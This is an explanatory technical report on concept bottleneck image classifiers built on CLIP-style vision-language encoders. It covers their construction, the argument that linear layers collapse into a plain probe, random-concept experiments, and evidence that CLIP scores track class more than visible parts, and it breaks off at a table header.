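# Flexibility and Interpretability in Concept Bottleneck Models Built on Vision-Language Encoders

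## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what does a vision-language encoder change?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is an image classifier that works in two stages. The first stage scores an image on each of a list of named concepts, such as "red wing" or "hooked bill". The second stage predicts the class, such as the species of a bird, from those scores alone. This design lets a person read the scores behind a prediction. An ordinary neural network goes from pixels to label through layers of unnamed numbers, so someone who doubts its answer has little to examine.

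The first CBMs needed people to mark which concepts were present in thousands of training images. Most recent work replaces those people with a vision-language encoder, a pretrained pair of networks that maps images and texts into one vector space where matching pairs lie close together. CLIP is the standard example. Such an encoder can score an image for any concept that someone can write down. Much of the later research is about whether these scores measure the concepts they are named after.

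### Two stages and one sum

Predicting through human concepts goes back at least to work on faces and animals in 2009. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea its modern form. The prediction is written as f(g(x)), where g takes an image x to a list of concept scores and f takes the scores to a class. The layer that produces the scores is called the concept layer, and each of its units is named after one concept. The final classifier f is usually linear, so each class has one weight per concept, and the class score is the weighted sum of the concept scores.

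Take a bird photograph and a model with three concepts. The scores are 0.31 for "red wing", 0.24 for "white belly" and 0.18 for "pointed bill". For one species the weights are 4, −2 and 1. The class score is then

4 × 0.31 − 2 × 0.24 + 1 × 0.18 = 1.24 − 0.48 + 0.18 = 0.94.

The model computes such a sum for every species and picks the highest. The three terms are the explanation: the red wing spoke for this species, the white belly against it, and the bill hardly mattered. (Strictly, the reason for choosing one species over another lies in the difference between their terms. If the runner-up also has a weight of 4 on "red wing", that concept did nothing to separate the two.)

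The design is also meant to let people correct the model, as well as inspect it. Suppose a birder sees in the photograph that the belly is not white. She sets that score to 0, the term of −0.48 disappears, and the class score rises to 1.42. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention. They tried it on 36,369 knee x-rays, where the model grades osteoarthritis from 0 to 3 using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Replacing two of the predicted concepts with the values radiologists had recorded cut the typical error (root mean square) from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

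An intervention only makes sense if the score and its name agree, and that depends on the training. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of doing it:

- An independent model learns the two stages apart, and the final classifier learns from the true concept labels.
- A sequential model learns the concept layer first, then fits the final classifier to the scores which that layer actually produces.
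- A joint model learns both at once. It minimises the class error plus λ times the concept error, where λ is a number that the designer picks.

The joint model trains its concept predictions to improve class accuracy as well as to match the concept labels. As λ, the weight on the concept loss, approaches zero, the units no longer have to represent the concepts they are named after, and the model becomes an ordinary network. On the x-rays, the units of a joint model with λ = 0.01 had moved far enough from their named concepts that replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones made the model's class predictions slightly worse.

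### CUB, and the price of concept labels

The other dataset in that study, CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), appears throughout this field. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each labelled for 312 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour, back pattern and bill shape. Only a small share of the attributes applies to any one picture. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) shows a Brewer Blackbird with 28 of the 312 present and a Great Crested Flycatcher with 30.

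The labels are noisy because each came from a single crowdworker who was not a birding expert, and some attributes are hard to tell apart, such as a red belly and a rufous (reddish-brown) one. Koh and colleagues therefore cleaned the labels by majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows are labeled as having black wings, all crows get that label. They then dropped every attribute that was present in fewer than ten species, which left 112. After this cleaning, two birds of the same species always share the same concept labels, even when one is a juvenile or has its belly hidden behind a branch. Panousis and Marcos instead use the labels of each individual photograph, with all 312 attributes. Two papers that report how well a model predicts concepts on CUB may therefore be using different labels to measure it.

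With the cleaned labels, the bottleneck reduces accuracy somewhat on birds. Koh and colleagues report that the sequential model misclassified 24.3% of test images and the joint model 19.9%, against 17.5% for a comparable network trained without concepts. On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not worsen performance. Both results required people to label the concepts first, which Koh and colleagues name as the main drawback of the approach. Few datasets come with such labels, and every new concept requires more labelling.

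### How CLIP produces a concept score

CLIP offers a way around this. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet. One network turns an image into a vector, and a second turns a text into a vector of the same length. For each training batch of 32,768 pairs, the procedure computes the cosine similarity of every image vector with every text vector. The loss is low when true pairs have high similarity and mismatched pairs have low similarity, so the networks learn to match each image to its text and each text to its image.

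CLIP is not given explicit labels for concepts such as "wing", but after enough training on matching images with texts, the vector for "a bird with a red wing" should lie nearer to the vectors of images that fit the description than to those of images that do not. Radford and colleagues used this to classify images with no further training, by choosing the class name whose vector lay closest to the image's vector. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of object, this method was as accurate as the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on 1.28 million labelled examples.

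The step from classes to concepts is short. Replace the class names with concept names, and the concept score of image x for a text t is

score(x, t) = E_I(x) · E_T(t),

where E_I and E_T are the image and text encoders and the dot is the inner product, which equals the cosine similarity once both vectors have length one. The 0.31 for "red wing" in the sum above could be such a number. Because t can be any text at all, the model has an open vocabulary: its designer can use any concept that words can express, without a single labelled example of it.

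A similarity is a different kind of number from a supervised score, though. A concept layer trained on yes-or-no labels estimates how probable it is that the concept is present, so 0 and 1 have a plain meaning. CLIP's training only compares similarities with one another. Adding the same constant to every similarity in a batch would leave the loss exactly where it was, so no particular value stands for "present" or "absent". That makes an intervention awkward. The birder who wants to tell the model that the belly is not white has to decide what number says so, and 0 may be well outside the range in which the scores normally fall. (Koh and colleagues met a milder form of the problem on CUB, where their final classifier takes unbounded scores. They set a corrected score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its values in training.)

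### Four ways to build the concept layer

**Using the similarities directly.** The simplest construction has no trained concept layer. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) presents LaBo, a system that uses the language model GPT-3 to generate 500 sentences about each class. A second model cuts the sentences into short phrases, and a filter removes the class names. LaBo then selects a fixed number of phrases per class, favoring sets that cover the variety of the candidates and phrases whose CLIP similarities are high for a few classes and low for the rest. It uses these similarities unchanged as concept scores and learns only the weights of the final classifier.

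Yang and colleagues compared LaBo with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's image vectors without concepts. Averaged over 11 datasets, LaBo reached 63.4% accuracy with one training image per class, against 51.7% for the probe. With all the training data, LaBo reached 85.7% and the probe 87.4%. So the concepts raised accuracy considerably when data was scarce and lowered it by less than two points when data was plentiful.

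*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) arrives at a similar model by a different method. It takes an existing network, finds one direction in its vector space for each concept, and scores an image by how far its vector extends along that direction. In the basic version, each direction comes from example images with and without the concept, 50 pairs per concept, which may come from a different dataset. The text version uses CLIP's vector for the concept's name as the direction, so it needs no example images. Its vocabulary comes from ConceptNet, a public knowledge graph with entries such as "a cat has whiskers". On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the text version scored 83.3%, the version with labelled concepts 77.7%, and the network without a bottleneck 88.8%. The two versions differ in vocabulary as well as in the source of their scores, so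 the comparison doesn't show that text directions are better.

When the concepts alone don't predict the class well enough, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a "residual" connection directly from the image vector to the class. This recovers most of the lost accuracy, but predictions that use it no longer depend only on the concepts. They also warn that CLIP is less reliable on specialised concepts, such as the "blue whitish veil" that dermatologists look for in a melanoma.

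**Training a layer to imitate the similarities.** Direct use ties the classifier to CLIP, which has to run on every new image. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed that tie with a method in four steps:

1. GPT-3 lists features, surroundings and superclasses for each class. Filters delete phrases that are too long, too close to a class name, too close to each other, or that CLIP barely responds to on the training images.
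2. CLIP computes the similarity of every training image with every remaining phrase.
3. A new linear layer on top of any image network learns to reproduce those similarities, one unit per phrase.
4. A sparse final classifier, with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, learns to predict the class from the units.

In the third step, the procedure standardises a unit's outputs over all the training images and CLIP's similarities between those images and the phrase, cubes both, and maximises the cosine between the two lists. Cubing gives the most weight to the images with the most extreme values. The procedure then removes any unit whose agreement with CLIP stays below 0.45 on held-out images, because Oikarinen and colleagues judged by hand that this cutoff marks an interpretable unit. This check measures only agreement with CLIP and uses no human labels.

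The method scaled to ImageNet, where a model with 4,505 concepts reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the original network. On CUB, the method reached 74.3%, compared with 76.7%, using 211 concepts from GPT-3 and none of the human attribute labels. Many variants have followed, including one described in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) that also predicts where in the image each concept occurs.

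*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) keeps the trained concept layer but takes its training labels from Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary object detector. Given an image and a phrase, the detector draws boxes around the regions that match the phrase and gives each box a confidence score. Srivastava and colleagues run it on the training images with phrases from a language model. They label a concept "yes" for an image if the detector finds a box for it with enough confidence, and "no" otherwise. They also drop any phrase that never gets such a box, which should remove concepts nobody can see in a picture, such as "loud music", which had appeared in the label-free model. The concept layer then trains on these labels much as it would on human ones, and also on crops around single boxes, each labelled only with the concept inside.

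When labelling an image, the detector looks only for the phrases that the language model proposed for that image's class. If the language model did not list "red wing" for a species, every photograph of that species gets a "no" for red wings, even if the wings are red.

**Finding directions first and naming them afterwards.** The three constructions so far begin with a list of words and hope that the encoder can detect them. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, reversed the order. They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image vectors. This is a small network that rebuilds each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and its loss adds a penalty on the total activation to the error of reconstruction:

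loss = ‖rebuilt vector − original vector‖² + λ · (sum of activations).

The penalty pushes most activations to zero, so each image uses only a few directions. Rao and colleagues named each direction after the word with the closest CLIP text vector, choosing from the 20,000 most frequent English words. The activations serve as concept scores, and the same concept layer supports classifiers for ImageNet, scenes and small images.

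A direction may not correspond to something a person would recognise, and the list may not contain the right word for it. In a user study, people found the images associated with a direction less consistent when the direction lay further from its assigned word. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) point out in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* that users of this method also cannot fix the vocabulary in advance. A dermatologist who needs a score for one particular sign may find that no direction is labelled with it.

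Newer methods continue this approach. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) also extracts concepts from the encoder's vectors first, then uses a multimodal language model to name them. *AnyBottle* (2026) keeps the vocabulary small by adding concepts one at a time from a pool of discovered concepts, each time choosing the one that best accounts for the model's current mistakes. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) converts existing image classifiers into concept bottleneck models without CLIP or concept labels.

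### Two meanings of flexibility

These papers use "flexibility" in two largely unrelated senses. One is freedom for the designer. Oikarinen and colleagues use the term to mean that a method needs no labelled concepts and works with any network, while Srivastava and colleagues use it to mean an unlimited number of concepts and a free choice of network.

Panousis and Marcos also use "flexibility" in that sense once, but they formally define it as a property of the trained model: "the model's capacity to optimize predictive performance while, potentially, deviating from strict semantic alignment". From here on, this report uses "flexibility" only in the formal sense and calls the freedom to choose concepts in words "open vocabulary".

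The weight of 4 on "red wing" shows what the definition covers. Training produced that weight because it reduced the number of misclassified species, and the loss for the final classifier contains no term for whether any wing in the picture is red. Suppose CLIP gives photographs of one brown marsh bird a high similarity with "red wing" because of the reeds behind it. A large weight then improves accuracy, but the explanation cites a red wing that the bird doesn't have. Leakage means that concept scores carry information about the class beyond what the concepts express, and Panousis and Marcos treat this case as one form of it.

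A model can have either freedom without the other. The joint x-ray model with λ = 0.01 used ten fixed clinical concepts, all labeled by humans, rather than an open vocabulary, but its scores still drifted from what those concepts meant. Conversely, an open-vocabulary model whose scores accurately reflected the pictures would have little room for flexibility, at least in its concept layer.

The tension is also older than CLIP. Attribute-based zero-shot learning aimed to recognise classes that had no training images. A system learned attributes such as "striped" from some animals, then identified an unseen animal from a written list of its attributes. Panousis and Marcos trace CBMs back to this work. By their account, the early systems of 2009 predicted each attribute separately, and later ones tuned both steps together for class accuracy. This raised class accuracy but often lowered the accuracy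 of individual attributes. Classifiers also scored well on attributes that no photograph can show, because they relied on whatever in the scene tended to accompany them. Some researchers responded by modelling how unreliable each attribute prediction was, and others added constraints meant to keep the attributes true to their meaning.

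## Why can a model classify well with meaningless concepts?

In most of these models, the concept layer multiplies the image vector by one matrix and the final classifier multiplies the result by another. Two matrix multiplications in a row are equivalent to one, so a model with enough concepts can compute exactly what a linear probe computes, whatever its concepts are named. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the concept scores match those names.

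### How two matrices become one

Write v for the image vector, which has d entries, and T for the concept matrix, which has one row for each of the k concepts. The rows are CLIP's text vectors in LaBo and learned weights in a label-free model, and in both cases the concept scores are s = Tv. If W holds the weights of a linear final classifier, with one row per class, the class scores are

Ws = W(Tv) = (WT)v.

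The product WT has one row per class and one column per entry of v, so it is a linear probe. Many of these models also standardise the concept scores and add a constant to each class score, but a probe's weights and constants can absorb those steps.

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) call this the linearity problem and find it in label-free models, post-hoc models and VLG-CBM. VLG-CBM trains its concept layer to output probabilities, which are not linear in v, but the argument still applies because its final classifier uses the raw numbers from which those probabilities are computed. The sparse autoencoder of Rao and colleagues is different because it sets negative activations to zero before passing them to the final classifier.

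So every linear model of this kind computes a linear probe, and its concepts determine which probes it can compute. It can reproduce a probe with weight matrix P if some W satisfies WT = P. Each row of WT is a weighted sum of the rows of T, which are the concept directions. Such a W therefore exists exactly when every row of P lies in the row space of T, the set of all such weighted sums. If T has d linearly independent rows, its row space contains every vector with d entries, so the model can reproduce every probe.

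A small example shows how little the concepts themselves matter. Suppose image vectors have only two entries, and the best rule for telling two bird species apart is v₁ − v₂, where a positive result means the first species. Take two nonsense concepts with the directions (2, 1) and (1, 1), and give them the weights 2 and −3. An image with the vector (0.6, 0.2) gets the concept scores

2 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.4 and 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8,

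and the class score

2 × 1.4 − 3 × 0.8 = 2.8 − 2.4 = 0.4,

which equals 0.6 − 0.2. The match holds for every image, because 2 × (2, 1) − 3 × (1, 1) = (1, −1). Now name the nonsense concepts "red wing" and "white belly". The model will explain this bird by saying that the red wing added 2.8 and the white belly took away 2.4, although neither number has anything to do with wings or bellies.

The two directions do have to be independent. If the second were (4, 2), its score would always be twice the first direction's score, and no choice of weights would give v₁ − v₂.

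Training has no reason to prefer meaningful concepts either. The classification loss depends on T and W only through their product, so any two concept sets with d independent directions can reach the same lowest loss. (In practice most of these models also penalise large or numerous weights in W. One concept set may then need more weight than another to express the same rule, so the choice of set can still make some difference.)

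The label-free ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts, which is enough to reproduce any probe on its 2,048-entry image vectors if enough of the concept directions are independent. The CUB model has only 211 concepts for vectors of 512 entries, so there are many probes it cannot reproduce. It might still reproduce the one its task requires, or come close.

Srivastava and colleagues worked out how close a layer of random concepts can come. They draw every entry of T from a standard normal distribution and ask how well the best linear classifier on the resulting scores can imitate one row w of a probe. On average over the random draws, the squared error is at most

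λ × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖² when k < d, and zero when k ≥ d,

where λ is the variance of the image vectors along the direction in which they vary most. The factor 1 − k/d has a simple origin. The k random directions span a random k-dimensional subspace, and on average such a subspace captures a share k/d of the squared length of any fixed vector. With 128 random concepts and 512 entries, it captures a quarter of w.

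That formula gives a worst-case bound, by which random concepts would do badly until their number got close to d. It is calculated as if the images varied as much along the part of w that the concepts miss as they do along any other direction. Image vectors from trained networks tend to vary a lot in a few directions and very little in the rest, so the real error can be much smaller.

### Why fewer concepts can be enough

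Suppose every image in the earlier example with two-entry vectors lies on the line v₂ = v₁/2. The rule v₁ − v₂ then equals v₁/2. A single nonsense concept with the direction (2, 1) scores each image at 2.5 × v₁, and a weight of 0.2 turns that into the correct class score. One concept is enough because the images fill only one dimension. It would fail only if its direction were exactly perpendicular to the line, like (1, −2), which scores every image at zero. A direction drawn at random has zero probability of being exactly perpendicular.

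Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, prove the general version. They make three assumptions:

1. The image vectors lie in an m-dimensional linear subspace. Each can be written as v = Uz, where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace and z is a list of m coordinates.
2. The original classifier is linear up to the final softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities. Its class scores are Pv.
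3. The concept layer computes s = σ(Tv), where T is a random Gaussian matrix with at least m rows, and σ is a function that one can undo, such as tanh or no change at all.

The proof then recovers the image vector from the meaningless scores. Undoing σ gives σ⁻¹(s) = Tv = TUz. The matrix M = TU has k rows and m columns, and because T is random, those columns are independent with probability one. M therefore has a left inverse, M† = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ, and multiplying by it gives back the coordinates: z = M†σ⁻¹(s). From z one gets the image vector v = Uz, and from v the original class scores Pv. In one line, the final classifier computes

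class scores = P U M† σ⁻¹(s).

When d-dimensional vectors lie in an m-dimensional subspace, preserving all their information takes only m random concepts rather than d. For example, if vectors of 2,048 entries lay in a 50-dimensional subspace, 50 random concepts would be enough to classify exactly as well as the original network.

Two things limit how far this result applies to real models. If σ is tanh, the final classifier has to undo it, which a linear classifier cannot do. With the usual linear classifier, the exact result therefore holds only when σ leaves the scores unchanged. Real image vectors also lie near a subspace at best, not exactly in it. With barely more than m concepts, M can be close to singular, and inverting it then magnifies the part of each vector outside the subspace. A real model would therefore benefit from some extra concepts.

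The subspace may also be too simple a picture. Many researchers think that the vectors inside trained networks lie on or near a curved surface of low dimension, an idea known as the manifold hypothesis. The argument for that case builds on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 result about random projections. It concerns n points and a tolerance ε. In the form that *Exploiting random projections and sparsity with random forests and gradient boosting methods* (2017) gives, a projection to q dimensions can keep the squared distance between every pair of points within a factor of 1 ± ε, provided that

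q ≥ 8 ln(n) / ε²,

and several kinds of random matrix achieve this with high probability. The original number of dimensions d does not appear in the formula. The number of points enters only through its logarithm, for a reason that *The Statistical Compass* (2026) traces to the proof. For any one pair, a random projection is very unlikely to distort the distance much, and the chance shrinks exponentially as q grows. Guarding against failure in all pairs at once therefore costs only the logarithm of the number of pairs.

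For 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-100 training set, a tolerance of 0.5 requires 347 random directions. Doubling the number of images adds only about 22. But a tolerance of 0.1 requires 8,656 directions, far more than the number of entries in a typical image vector. The lemma explains why the number of concepts needed can grow slowly with the number of images, but its constants are too loose to predict how many a given model needs.

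A projection that roughly preserves the distances between vectors also roughly preserves their inner products, because the inner product of two vectors follows from their lengths and the distance between them. A linear classifier scores each class using the inner product of the image vector with that class's weight vector. If the correct class scores higher than the others by a clear margin, the classifier will still choose it after the projection.

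The basic lemma covers a finite list of points, but a classifier must also work on images outside that list. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore use a 2009 theorem by Baraniuk and Wakin, which covers every point on a smooth surface. The number of random directions required grows linearly with the surface's dimension m, but only logarithmically with its volume, its curvature and d. If the projection preserves the geometry, the original vectors can in principle be recovered, though on a curved surface this may require a nonlinear classifier. Schmalwasser and colleagues acknowledge that the manifold hypothesis may fail in some settings. In that case the guarantee from Srivastava and colleagues still holds, and the error reaches zero only as k approaches d.

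### Random strings, Roman law and random directions

The random-concept test measures how well trained classifiers do with meaningless scores in practice. It replaces the concepts with random words or directions, retrains the final classifier and checks whether accuracy falls. According to *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026), Yan and colleagues found in 2023 that random words could reach similar accuracy to proper concepts.

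Tapli and colleagues ran the test with two kinds of unsuitable vocabulary on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They generated the first vocabulary as 2,500 strings of random lowercase letters, such as "hboxpfschan". They took the second from the Wikipedia page on Roman law, extracting its nouns, verbs and adjectives and removing near-duplicates, which left terms like "mancipatio", "magistrate" and "emperors". A text encoder can process gibberish as easily as words, so the model could otherwise work much like a label-free one. They put a linear concept layer on top of a ResNet-50 and used a vision-language encoder called SAIL in place of CLIP.

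The linear models classified more than 85% of the images correctly with either vocabulary. A linear probe on the same image vectors reached 91.3%, and a linear model with ordinary concepts from GPT-3 reached 88.0%.

The linear models fell a few points short of the probe, so Tapli and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the behaviour of such a model is independent of its concept set. The penalty on the classifier's weights probably accounts for part of the gap. The learned concept layer may also have had fewer independent directions than the image vector has entries, since it was imitating the similarities of a different encoder. The gap is still small, given that every concept had been replaced with gibberish.

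Random strings may not be entirely meaningless to a text encoder, since some resemble words and the encoder may place them close to something visual. Schmalwasser and colleagues avoid this problem by using no text. For CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, they drew random directions in the vector space of a CLIP ResNet-50, scaled each to length one, and used the projections onto them as "concept scores". They kept the directions fixed and trained only a linear final classifier, with a penalty that favours sparse weights. They repeated this with increasing numbers of directions.

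Accuracy rose with the number of random directions and approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained several real concept bottleneck models, with concepts from ConceptNet, a GPT model and Broden, a collection of images with labelled concepts. These models performed about as well as random projections with the same number of units. Results on CUB, CIFAR-10 and a synthetic dataset were similar, with the named concepts only marginally ahead.

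In the same experiment, Schmalwasser and colleagues also trained a linear decoder to rebuild the original image vectors from the random scores. The decoder's error fell steadily as they added directions, while classification accuracy rose. This fits the explanation that the final classifier does well because the scores preserve the image vector. It doesn't prove that the classifier internally rebuilds the vector, but the classifier doesn't need to do so as a separate step, because reconstruction and classification are both linear and one set of weights can do both.

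These results depend on the classifier having many concepts. Srivastava and colleagues found that accuracy with random concepts drops quickly when each class may use only a few. At commonly used concept-layer sizes, though, a model would be nearly as accurate with meaningless concepts.

### Does a nonlinear concept layer fix the problem?

Since the collapse comes from multiplying two matrices, an obvious repair is to put something between them that is not a matrix. Tapli and colleagues use a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. (The abstract of their paper places it between the concept scores and the final classifier, but the method and experiments put it inside the concept layer.) The layer now has two matrices of its own:

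s = T₂ · ReLU(T₁v).

It learns to predict the similarities from the vision-language encoder by minimising the squared error. The final classifier stays linear.

Tapli and colleagues compared this model with the same model without the ReLU, training each ten times with GPT-3's concepts and ten times with the random strings. The linear model's accuracy hardly changed between the two vocabularies. The nonlinear model's accuracy was about 25 points lower with random strings on ImageNet100, and its results varied more from run to run. It also did significantly worse with random strings on Places365, a dataset of scenes. With the ReLU, accuracy therefore depends on the concept set, so a designer would at least notice if the vocabulary were useless.

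Tapli and colleagues go further and say that the ReLU forces predictions to pass genuinely through the concepts. The algebra does not support this. Write u for the hidden vector ReLU(T₁v). The class scores are then

Ws = W(T₂u) = (WT₂)u,

which is a linear probe on u. The collapse has moved back by one layer. If T₂ has enough independent rows, the final classifier can compute any linear rule on u, whatever names the concepts have, just as it could on v before.

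A ReLU layer can also pass a number through unchanged, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x for any x. For example, x = 0.4 gives 0.4 − 0, and x = −0.3 gives 0 − 0.3. A wide enough layer can therefore reproduce the old linear concept layer exactly, along with its original problem.

Accuracy probably fell by 25 points because the concept layer predicted the random-string similarities poorly and lost information about the classes. Those similarities are linear functions of SAIL's image vector. If the 2,500 random strings provide enough independent directions, a layer that predicted all the similarities perfectly would preserve the whole vector, and a linear classifier could do very well with it. If poor prediction did cause the fall, a better-trained nonlinear layer would be less sensitive to its vocabulary, whereas the repair depends on that sensitivity. Tapli and colleagues did not test this explanation.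 Their two vocabularies also differ in size, with 4,751 concepts from GPT-3 against 2,500 strings, which may explain some of the gap.

The nonlinear model reached about 85% accuracy with GPT-3's concepts. The nonsense model scored 25 points lower, at roughly 60%, but guessing on this task gives only 1%, so the random strings still carried a lot of information about the classes.

A larger limitation is that the comparison tests a whole vocabulary at once. Suppose a nonlinear model uses sensible bird concepts, and someone swaps the names "red wing" and "white belly" after training. Every score, weight and prediction stays the same, so accuracy does too, but any explanation that mentions either concept is now wrong. A model that bases its "red wing" score on the reeds behind the bird could also still be far more accurate than one that uses random strings. If accuracy depends on the concept set,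 the set as a whole carries useful information, but any particular score may still be wrong.

The ReLU also lowered accuracy on ImageNet100, from 88.0% to 82.3%. Tapli and colleagues recovered some of this through knowledge distillation, training the final classifier to imitate the class scores of a linear probe as well as to predict the right class. This raised accuracy to 85.6% for the nonlinear model and 90.4% for the linear one. Combining distillation with the ReLU is slightly odd, because distillation rewards the classifier for reproducing a linear probe through the concept scores, which was the original worry. Tapli and colleagues say that the distilled models need further checks for leakage.

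### A layer that the classifier can bypass may still be correct

The scores in a linear concept bottleneck model can still be meaningful. In the two-entry example, suppose v₁ measures how red the wing is and v₂ how white the belly is. A model with the correct concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the weights 1 and −1 computes v₁ − v₂, as does the model with the nonsense concepts. Both models are linear, collapse into the same probe, and agree on every image, but only the first gives a correct explanation.

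Schmalwasser and colleagues built Elements, a synthetic dataset of simple objects with a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. When they trained a linear concept layer on correct labels for images from the task itself, it identified the concepts with an accuracy of 1.00, and its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the reference directions. They then replaced the trained final classifier with one that applies the true rule from concepts to classes, which only works if the scores represent the intended concepts. Accuracy was still 1.00. The linearity argument therefore applies even to a model whose concept scores are correct.

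The condition was favourable, since most open-vocabulary models learn from surrogate labels, which another model supplies with some errors. But the case shows that the collapse comes from what the final classifier can do with the scores. Whether the scores are correct depends on how the concept layer learned them.

Even when the concept scores are correct, the final classifier may use information in them beyond the concepts they represent. A score can take many values, so two images that both show a red object can get slightly different scores for "red", and a trained classifier can use those differences if they help it predict the class. On the same Elements model, one measure of this leakage was 0.56 for the trained classifier, where zero means no leakage, but a second measure was only 0.004.

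## How well do vision-language models detect the concepts they are asked about?

Most open-vocabulary models take their concept scores from CLIP or learn to imitate them, so CLIP's mistakes about a picture can end up in the explanation. CLIP often makes mistakes about body parts and other local details. Across photographs of one bird species, its average score for a feature such as "long tail" is nearly the same whether or not the feature is visible. Some other vision-language models detect concepts much better on certain datasets, though part of that advantage may come from how researchers made the labels.

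### What contrastive training rewards

CLIP learned by matching whole images to whole captions. Suppose a training batch contains a photograph of a crow with the caption "a crow with black wings on a fence". Recognising the crow is usually enough to find the right caption, because the batch is unlikely to contain another caption that differs only in how it describes the wings. Training therefore does little to make the encoder detect whether the wings are in view.

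Captions that mention black wings tend to accompany pictures of crows and similar birds, so the text vector for "black wing" can end up close to the vectors for crow photographs in general, even those that show only the head. A concept bottleneck model would then give the black wing as a reason for predicting "crow", even though the wing score was high because the photograph showed a crow.

Colours raise a similar problem. "A red bird with black wings" and "a black bird with red wings" contain the same words in a different order. An encoder that detects red, black, bird and wings, but not which part has which colour, will still match most images to their captions.

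Sammani and Deligiannis (2024), in *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge*, used CLIP to describe single parts of an object. They drew a red circle around each part, or blurred everything outside it, so that the image vector would reflect that region. Many different parts still had the same closest description, so they added a separate matching step to make the descriptions more varied.

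### The same class with and without the concept

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested directly whether CLIP's score depends on a concept being visible. Each of their comparisons uses two classes and one concept that is strongly linked to the first class and absent from the second. One comparison on CUB, for example, uses the Orchard Oriole, the Least Auklet and "long tail". They draw three random groups of images:

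- orioles with a long tail in view,
- orioles without one in view,
- auklets, which never have one.

They then average CLIP's score for "long tail" within each group. They make ten such comparisons on CUB, ten on ImageNet and nine on MonumAI, a collection of 908 photographs of monuments labelled with architectural styles and elements such as pointed arches. They repeat the sampling ten times for each comparison. The scores below appear to be cosine similarities multiplied by 100.

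| Dataset | First class, concept present | First class, concept absent | Second class, concept absent | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

A failure occurs when the group of photographs without the concept gets a higher average score than the group with it. Random guessing would give a failure rate of 50%. Averaging cancels some of the random variation between photographs, so if CLIP responded even weakly to the presence of the concept, reasonably large groups should produce few failures.

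The image's class affects the concept score far more than whether the relevant part is visible. On CUB, switching species lowers the score by 2.88 points, while removing the concept raises it by 0.03. The class effect on ImageNet is partly due to the choice of pairs, since some combine very different classes, such as a fountain pen and a howler monkey. The CUB pairs are more similar, but one wrongly treats the Rock Wren, a greyish-brown bird, as lacking a "brown or grayish body". That mistake would tend to raise the second species' score, so the true class effect on CUB may be slightly larger than the table shows.

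The comparison within a species has weaknesses too. On CUB, Grounding DINO, the object detector used by VLG-CBM, labels which photographs show the concept, and its errors would make any real difference look smaller. These errors can't be the whole explanation, because results were similar on ImageNet and MonumAI, which have separate part annotations. Kazmierczak and colleagues also note that photographs without a given part are more often close-ups, which tend to get higher scores. CLIP may therefore respond slightly to a visible tail, but the closer framing of the other photographs may cancel the effect, in which case the score would still mislead a reader.

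Kazmierczak and colleagues also measured how well the score separates individual images of the first class. They used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. The raw CLIP score reached 0.485 on CUB, 0.495 on ImageNet and 0.550 on MonumAI, where 0.5 is chance. (Their own correction, which favours the parts of the encoder that respond at the concept's location, raised these only to between 0.53 and 0.60.)

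A concept bottleneck model built on the raw scores still classified 65% of the CUB images correctly, among 200 species. The two results are compatible because the final classifier needs scores that differ between species, and CLIP's scores do. Information about whether a particular oriole's tail is in the frame would not help it tell an oriole from an auklet.

### Colours on the wrong part

Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that on CUB, CLIP also tends to assign a bird's main colour to its other parts. For example, their concepts for the Vermilion Flycatcher include "red body" and "black wing", but this bias would make a photograph of the bird score highly for "red wing" too. They noticed the pattern by inspecting examples and did not count how often it occurs.

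Debole and colleagues found something similar under more controlled conditions, using Shapes3d, a set of computer-generated scenes that each show one object against a coloured floor and wall. In models that took their concept scores from CLIP, the unit named "green object" also carried information about green and lime-coloured floors and walls, so its score indicated green somewhere in the scene more than a green object specifically. Those models also encoded little about the object's shape.

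Selvaraj and colleagues also compared CLIP's scores with human concept labels on three datasets. CUB has the most detailed attributes. AwA2 has 85 animal attributes, and RIVAL has 18 fairly easy ones.

| Dataset | Concepts | Class accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
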